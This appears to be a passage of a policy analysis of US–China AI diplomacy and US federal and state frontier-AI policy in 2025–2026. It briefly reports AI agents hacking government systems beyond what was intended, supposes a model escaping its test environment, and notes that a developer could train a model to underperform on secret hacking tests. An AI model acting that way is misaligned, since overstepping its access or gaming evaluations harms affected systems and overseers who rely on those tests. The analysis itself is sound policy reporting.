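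President Trump's own remarks to the General Assembly have been less uniformly hostile to international action. In 2025 he proposed an AI system to help verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. In his September 2026 address he renamed AI "superintelligence," but he did not commit the United States to any limit on what its companies build.

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a convention on AI that would legally bind the countries that ratify it. The United States signed it that day but does not appear to have ratified it since, so it isn't bound to carry it out. To ratify it, President Trump would have to change U.S. policy and would probably need the Senate's consent.

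Ratifying the convention would do very little to stop dangerous training. The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI, but lets each country choose how to deal with private companies. It exempts national security and most research on systems not yet available for use. Members must consider whether they need to ban certain uses of AI, but may decide against it.

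### From Geneva to Lima

Separate U.S. talks with China on AI began in Woodside, California, in November 2023, where Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious about an emergency channel for AI, the Los Angeles Times reported. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in 2024. According to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to U.S. export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally regard American proposals to restrict a capability as "a trap."

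Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding in Lima in November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The public wording covered only that decision, so an AI system could still warn of a missile launch or recommend a response. The Los Angeles Times describes the understanding more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. It included no inspections, and neither country could easily check whether the other was honouring it.

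Sullivan thought its main value was in showing that the two governments could agree on something about AI. He advised Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but found the team uninterested.

### The change of tone in 2026

That changed in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing with its skill at breaking into computer systems. Before Trump's state visit to Beijing that month, American officials discussed reviving the emergency channel, but they still did not favor an AI treaty. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that there was almost no support among U.S. policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

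Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained why the administration was willing to discuss AI guardrails with China. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he doubted the talks would happen if China were ahead, and he expected to spread American practices and values to the rest of the world. By that reasoning, the administration could become less interested in talks if the American lead shrank.

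On September 20, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal did not cover chip export controls, which had dominated the Chinese side of the Geneva meeting, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two presidents had agreed to set up the incident channel and continue the dialogue in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the Chinese announcement.

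The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry, however, continued to call it AI.

### What the incident channel would need

The channel is close to the least demanding kind of agreement described earlier, a duty to tell other governments about serious incidents. But the two governments have so far announced only the channel itself, and neither has published rules on when they must use it. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

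An AI agent could break into a Chinese government network while its American developer is testing it, and China might mistake this for a deliberate attack. An early message from Washington could help, although Chinese officials might not believe it. Such a break-in is plausible, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. California requires large developers to report incidents, but Congress has not passed any of the bills described earlier that would make reporting a federal requirement. Until it passes one, the U.S. government might learn of an incident too late to warn anyone.

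Brookings researcher Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would keep minor reports from filling the channel. It would also exclude a model's escape from its test environment if the escape did no damage, though people worried about losing control of AI most want governments to share that kind of warning.

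Chinese negotiators seem to want something firmer than a hotline. Drawing on a person involved in the talks on the Chinese side, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the two countries should define a major risk and agree on reporting deadlines, what information to share and what happens if one of them fails to report. If those are Beijing's official aims, they go further than anything Washington has announced. The commentary also cites California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that his state could build trust and a framework first. California could share its experience but cannot make a treaty with China.

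### Shenzhen and the unwritten understanding

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on November 10, Bessent described the American aims for the next round. He wanted the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Sharing test methods could help both governments recognise a dangerous model, but it would not require either to stop building one.

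Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) contrasted Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. Trump was more accommodating afterwards. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes," as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that "whoever wins SI wins." He may see no conflict between these statements, because the United States would not necessarily lose its lead under a rule that applied equally to both countries.

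On November 20 Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two descriptions of it that do not quite match. He first said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, which could cover everything from choosing a target to moving supplies. He then said no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved, which would allow a commander to approve an operation once and let AI systems choose the targets.

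Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises much the same question of whether one approval would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike. The answer is important because war moves quickly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could start relying on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay in human hands. A person might then take part in every decision but contribute very little to it.

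VOA reported that neither government put the understanding in a written statement after the talks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep the technology under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed in the meeting but preferred not to publicise it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into something more specific. Without a text, outsiders can't tell which happened, and the two governments could later give different accounts of it.

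Compliance would be hard to monitor even with a written agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check it. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but would have much less evidence of whether an officer really considered an AI recommendation before approving it. Meanwhile, both armed forces are adopting more AI. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

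It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but officials planned a separate session. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, said the two governments had confirmed the session for November 27. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due later that month. Neither government appears to have published an outcome, so there is no public evidence that the incident channel is working or that its rules exist. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

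### What China will accept

Xi has called for AI to stay under human control, but his government has not publicly offered to limit its development. It has called for more cooperation through the UN and for every country to have an equal right to develop AI, and it objects to exclusive groups that obstruct others. In 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. It also set a target for more than 70% of the relevant parts of the economy to use AI devices and agents by 2027, rising to 90% by 2030. A government that wants to spread AI this quickly has little interest in a general slowdown, though it could in principle accept a cap on the few largest training runs.

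China's domestic AI rules are stricter than those of the United States in some respects. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must submit many of their services for a security assessment and registration. Those rules focus heavily on political content in chatbot responses, so they are not evidence that the Chinese government would restrict a powerful model it wanted.

American experts disagree about how far China is pursuing superintelligence. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that China sees several races and is concentrating on using AI throughout its economy. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China chose this focus freely. He pointed out that leaders of Chinese laboratories complain of too little compute and that some have said they may never catch up with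 the Americans.

The two explanations have different implications for a treaty. If China prefers practical applications, a cap on training would barely affect its plans, and its main worry would be inspections. If only a shortage of chips is holding it back, a cap would end its chance of catching up just as its own chip industry improved. The Los Angeles Times suggested that China might cite its weaker position to win concessions, as it did in earlier negotiations, including those on joining the World Trade Organization. Washington now thinks the results of those negotiations disadvantaged American companies. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment noted that some people in the American AI world suspect a hidden programme behind the talk of applications. Declarations and dialogues will not settle that suspicion, because neither gives inspectors access.

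### How far the United States stands apart

The table lists the main texts and agreements. None of them limits the training of AI models.

| Text or agreement | Legal force | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration (2023) | Not binding | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | Not binding | Endorsed | Did not sign |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Binding on countries that ratify it, once in force | Signed; apparently not ratified | Not a signatory |
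| Lima understanding on nuclear weapons (2024) | Not binding | Agreed | Agreed |
| Paris statement (2025) | Not binding | Declined | Endorsed |
| Members of the UN scientific panel (2026) | Advisory body | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Not binding | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Incident channel (2026) | No binding text published | Agreed | Agreed |
| Understanding on military decisions (2026) | Unwritten | Announced by Bessent | Not confirmed in its published account |

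The United States is most isolated at the UN, where its closest allies voted for a panel that it opposed. Its record at the summits is much less unusual, since it has endorsed as many of the four summit texts as China has, and Britain joined it in refusing the Paris statement. The EU's position on binding rules is the furthest from Washington's, but its AI Act doesn't cap training either.

There is no treaty limiting AI training that Trump could sign, even if he dropped his objection to global governance. The lack of a treaty does not prove that other governments share his view. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, so a cap without it would achieve little, and diplomats have few reasons to spend years negotiating one that it has already rejected. The U.S. refusal may therefore keep such treaties from being negotiated at all, an effect that its voting record does not show.

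The US government seems more willing to discuss AI's risks with China alone than with many countries at once. Trump has said that no other country is close to the United States and China in AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues reflects a similar judgement, since only those two countries would initially have seats on its council. Starting bilaterally would also avoid the UN bodies that Kratsios objects to.

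Starting with two countries would not remove the main obstacle, which is that both expect to gain from continuing AI development. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told a panel that the September summit's modest results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because the United States is ahead and China is close enough to think it can catch up. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks, and Bessent has said much the same. A rapid Chinese advance could make Trump less free to approve them, even though it would make an agreement more urgent.

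## U.S. federal policy on frontier AI

President Trump has resisted binding limits on AI at home as well as abroad. Since January 2025 his administration has issued several orders and plans on AI and signed an accord with leading companies. None of them bars companies from training a model or requires them to ask permission first.

### What each measure requires

| Measure | Who has to act | Legal duty on AI developers |
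|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the 2023 order (January 2025) | Federal agencies | None; it ended a duty to report safety tests |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Federal agencies | None |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | Federal agencies; states risk losing funds | None |
| Legislative framework (March 2026) | Nobody; it is a request to Congress | None |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Federal agencies | None; developers may share models early |
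| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six companies, voluntarily | None |

In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. A company that reported alarming results could still continue development. President Trump revoked the order in his first week back in office and later called it an "attempt to paralyze this industry." No general federal reporting requirement has replaced it.

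The AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed more than 90 steps for federal agencies, such as speeding up permits for data centres and testing frontier models for national security threats. Biden's former AI Safety Institute took on the testing. The Trump administration has renamed the institute twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

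Trump's next order, Executive Order 14365, targeted state AI laws (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It required the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and make the states that passed them ineligible for some of the money left in a federal broadband programme. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants. The order also called for a proposal to Congress, which the White House published on March 20, 2026. The proposal asked for what the administration calls a "minimally burdensome national standard," which has no effect unless Congress enacts it.

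Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, comes closest to government review of models before release. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models." A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing.

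Because the tests cover hacking, a model exceptionally good at designing pathogens but poor at breaking into computers might not qualify. The 30 days also come late if the concern is development itself, since the developer may have been using the model internally for months by then.

Trump had nearly signed a stronger version in May that would have given the government 90 days with each model. The White House invited AI executives to the signing ceremony, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Newsday (2026) reported that Trump feared the policy could weaken America's technological lead. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant who attributed the delay to objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI.

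The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups was still asking Trump to publish it, according to the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation. Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, since a developer that had seen them could train a model to do badly on them. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who gets early access to a model.

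### The White House Accord

Trump signed the accord on September 29 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to hire an outside auditor. An independent committee of each company's board would oversee this work.

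The accord goes further than the June order by covering training. The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, which addresses the kind of break-in that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies promised to fix any problem an auditor finds, but not to stop training in the meantime.

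Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord could still have some indirect legal effect. WilmerHale advises companies to make sure their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A state attorney general might, for example, treat a false claim of compliance as deceiving customers.

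The signatories also left open the possibility of binding rules. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.

On December 3 officials met the companies and set the first dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by December 31. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. Outsiders will therefore be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may not learn what the auditor found, because publishing the findings isn't among the four commitments.

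### Why the administration opposes binding rules

Trump's most frequent reason for limiting AI regulation is competition with China. In the December 2025 order, he described "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argued that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. In November 2026, he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that China had no such restrictions and that he did not want American restrictions to leave the United States in "a deep second position," according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

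China has rules on public chatbots, so he is wrong if he meant that it does not regulate AI at all, but his claim is more defensible if he meant that it does not limit the training of frontier models. Even so, the argument is much stronger against a long pause than against an audit. If the American lead is about seven months, as Finke estimates, the United States could lose it by halting alone for a year, whereas a safety report might take a few staff a few weeks. The argument is also weaker against a treaty that held back both countries, provided each could check on the other.

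The economic case for light regulation is that it attracts investment. In his order, Trump credits his policies with trillions of dollars of investment, but companies had strong commercial reasons to build data centres anyway, and the two effects are hard to separate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. If state laws slowed adoption only a little, most of the gain would disappear.

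The administration's statements abroad and at home show a distrust of central regulators. In the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), officials presented rejecting global governance as the way to "real AI sovereignty." After the accord was signed, Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing," according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. People who share this distrust doubt that officials can keep up with the technology, and the government's shortage of AI experts lends that doubt some support.

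The administration applies the principle of local governance unevenly. Its delegation argued for it in New Delhi, but at home the administration wants one national standard instead of fifty state ones. Trump's December order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure rule for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. In both settings, the administration seems to want as few rules as possible, whichever level of government makes them.

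### Whether the policy has changed

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend access to two Anthropic models for foreign nationals only, but Anthropic cut off all users to comply. This intervention was far stronger than anything in the June order, and it came from an administration that had promised not to hinder the industry.

Trump sees no contradiction, and wrote on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," crediting his administration with stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Boak (2026) also reports in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* that relations with the company were already poor and that the Pentagon had tried to label its models a security risk. The suspension may therefore have been partly due to a quarrel with Anthropic. But OpenAI also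 had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, which suggests officials were worried about more than one company.

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but creating it gave nobody new authority to stop a training run. The announcement followed Trump's meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force is to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others.

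The Justice Department then formed its own Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI. The memorandum establishing it concentrates on people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents and fraudsters, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The memorandum also directs the task force to advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation."

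"I don't mind guardrails," Trump said in the *60 Minutes* interview, and he said he was open to working with Democrats on them. This was a clear change of tone from September. He did not say which guardrails he would accept, and he attached the condition about China.

The administration has changed its practice more than its policy. It now tests models before release when companies agree, and has shown that it will restrict a model it considers dangerous. Yet a company that starts a training run of 10²⁶ operations today does not have to give the federal government a general report on it, which Biden's order would have required. Officials have also published no standard for when they will intervene, so companies have less certainty than a statute would give them.

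Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) makes the best case that the June order is a more lasting change. The law firm calls the order voluntary in form but thinks it builds significant institutions, including the classified tests and a government-run review period. If Congress later made the review compulsory, officials would already have the tests and some experience using them. Trump could also change course without Congress by reviving Biden's reporting rule under the Defense Production Act, but he has shown no sign of wanting to.

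### The fight over state laws

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state AI laws by passing a statute, and an agency can sometimes do so under powers Congress has given it. A president cannot preempt them by order alone, which is why Executive Order 14365 relies on lawsuits and conditions on funding.

Trump's allies first tried to preempt state AI laws through Congress. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on those laws into a large budget bill, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed and even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it. By November, Republican lawmakers were looking for another way to pass preemption (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt also failed, and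 Trump signed his order three weeks later.

Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the Justice Department's litigation task force on January 9, 2026, just within the 30-day deadline. The department and xAI sued over a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices to the public. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Courts have not yet tested the administration's legal theory, but the threat of a lawsuit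 may have helped to weaken Colorado's law.

The White House also lobbied against a Republican bill in Utah, HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California does. On February 12 it wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its author, Doug Fiefia, says he withdrew it. In June he beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

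The dispute in Congress has moved from whether to preempt state laws to how. A draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also objected. The FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced in July, narrowed the preemption to new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

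On November 19 Trahan proposed floor preemption, under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. If the Act's 72-hour deadline for incident reports became a floor, California's 15-day deadline would no longer be enough, but New York could shorten its own to 48 hours. A state law might also be stricter in one respect and weaker in another. If it required reports within 48 hours but only about incidents that killed someone, a court would have to decide whether it was more or less protective than the federal rule. The full text, which Trahan has not released, may settle this.

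The wording would also affect any state that wanted to ban superintelligence. The June draft would probably have blocked such a ban, because the ban would regulate AI development. The July bill might not, because a ban is not a transparency, audit or reporting requirement. If federal law set only a minimum standard, a state would have a good argument for keeping its ban as a stricter law.

At a debate on December 1, Fiefia said states should keep authority over matters such as deepfakes and children's safety, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, wanted a consistent national standard and said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the aim (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. They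 differed little on catastrophic risk, where few people want fifty different rules. But Congress has not passed a federal rule, so a state that gave up its own law now would have nothing in its place.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and report that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. The poll result is weak evidence about support for banning superintelligence, because the question combined AI with data centres and some of those voters may have cared mainly about their electricity bills.

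The new majorities are large enough to pass a bill in the House and to control every committee, but ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. If every Democrat voted together, they would still need four Republicans to reach 60. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would take two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats would then need 31 votes beyond their own in the House and 11 in the Senate, if everyone votes. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the Sanders–Casar bill, the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938.

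The incoming congressional leaders have said more about investigating AI than about regulating it. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected next Speaker of the House, supported adding chip export limits to the annual defence bill. In October he declined to rule out a special committee on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one because it would take work away from them. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on December 1. His challenger, Chris Van Hollen, had backed a joint House-Senate committee, but Schumer has not said whether he wants one. Neither Jeffries nor Schumer appears to have endorsed a ban on superintelligence or any of the main frontier safety bills.

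Other senior Democrats have their own plans. Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposes that the government's standards institute lead the testing and verification of models. Maria Cantwell wants mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and Ted Lieu is pressing for his kill-switch bill. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and has just won a House seat, wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for companies that fall short. All of these proposals would let companies build more capable models if they met the conditions. A smaller group, including Sanders, Casar, Khanna and El-Sayed, wants outright bans but does not control the agenda.

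Some Republicans are also interested in regulation. Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov. In November Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, and two Democrats launched a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which already has more than two dozen members. Senator Hawley has written two AI bills with Democrats. He could be one of the four Republican votes that Senate Democrats need, but they would find it much harder to get the 11 needed to override a veto.

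Congress could avoid a separate vote on AI by adding a measure to the annual defence bill, as its leaders now plan to do with the chip controls. A president who objects must veto the whole bill. Trump did that in December 2020 over provisions unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him within days. This route suits reporting requirements or a testing programme better than a ban on superintelligence, which would be controversial enough to endanger the defence bill.

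Congress can investigate without the president's signature. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use subpoenas to examine chip export decisions, the renamed testing centre and how companies test their models before release. Committees could also demand the unpublished framework behind the June order and the reasons for suspending Anthropic's models.

The states may act before Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments, and many of their candidates promised to address data centres and digital surveillance. More state laws would give companies a stronger reason to want a federal statute, which could help the FRONTIER Act. Trump would be more likely to sign the July version of the bill, because it blocks some of those state laws, but Trahan has moved away from that version. Her Republican co-author has so far not joined her.
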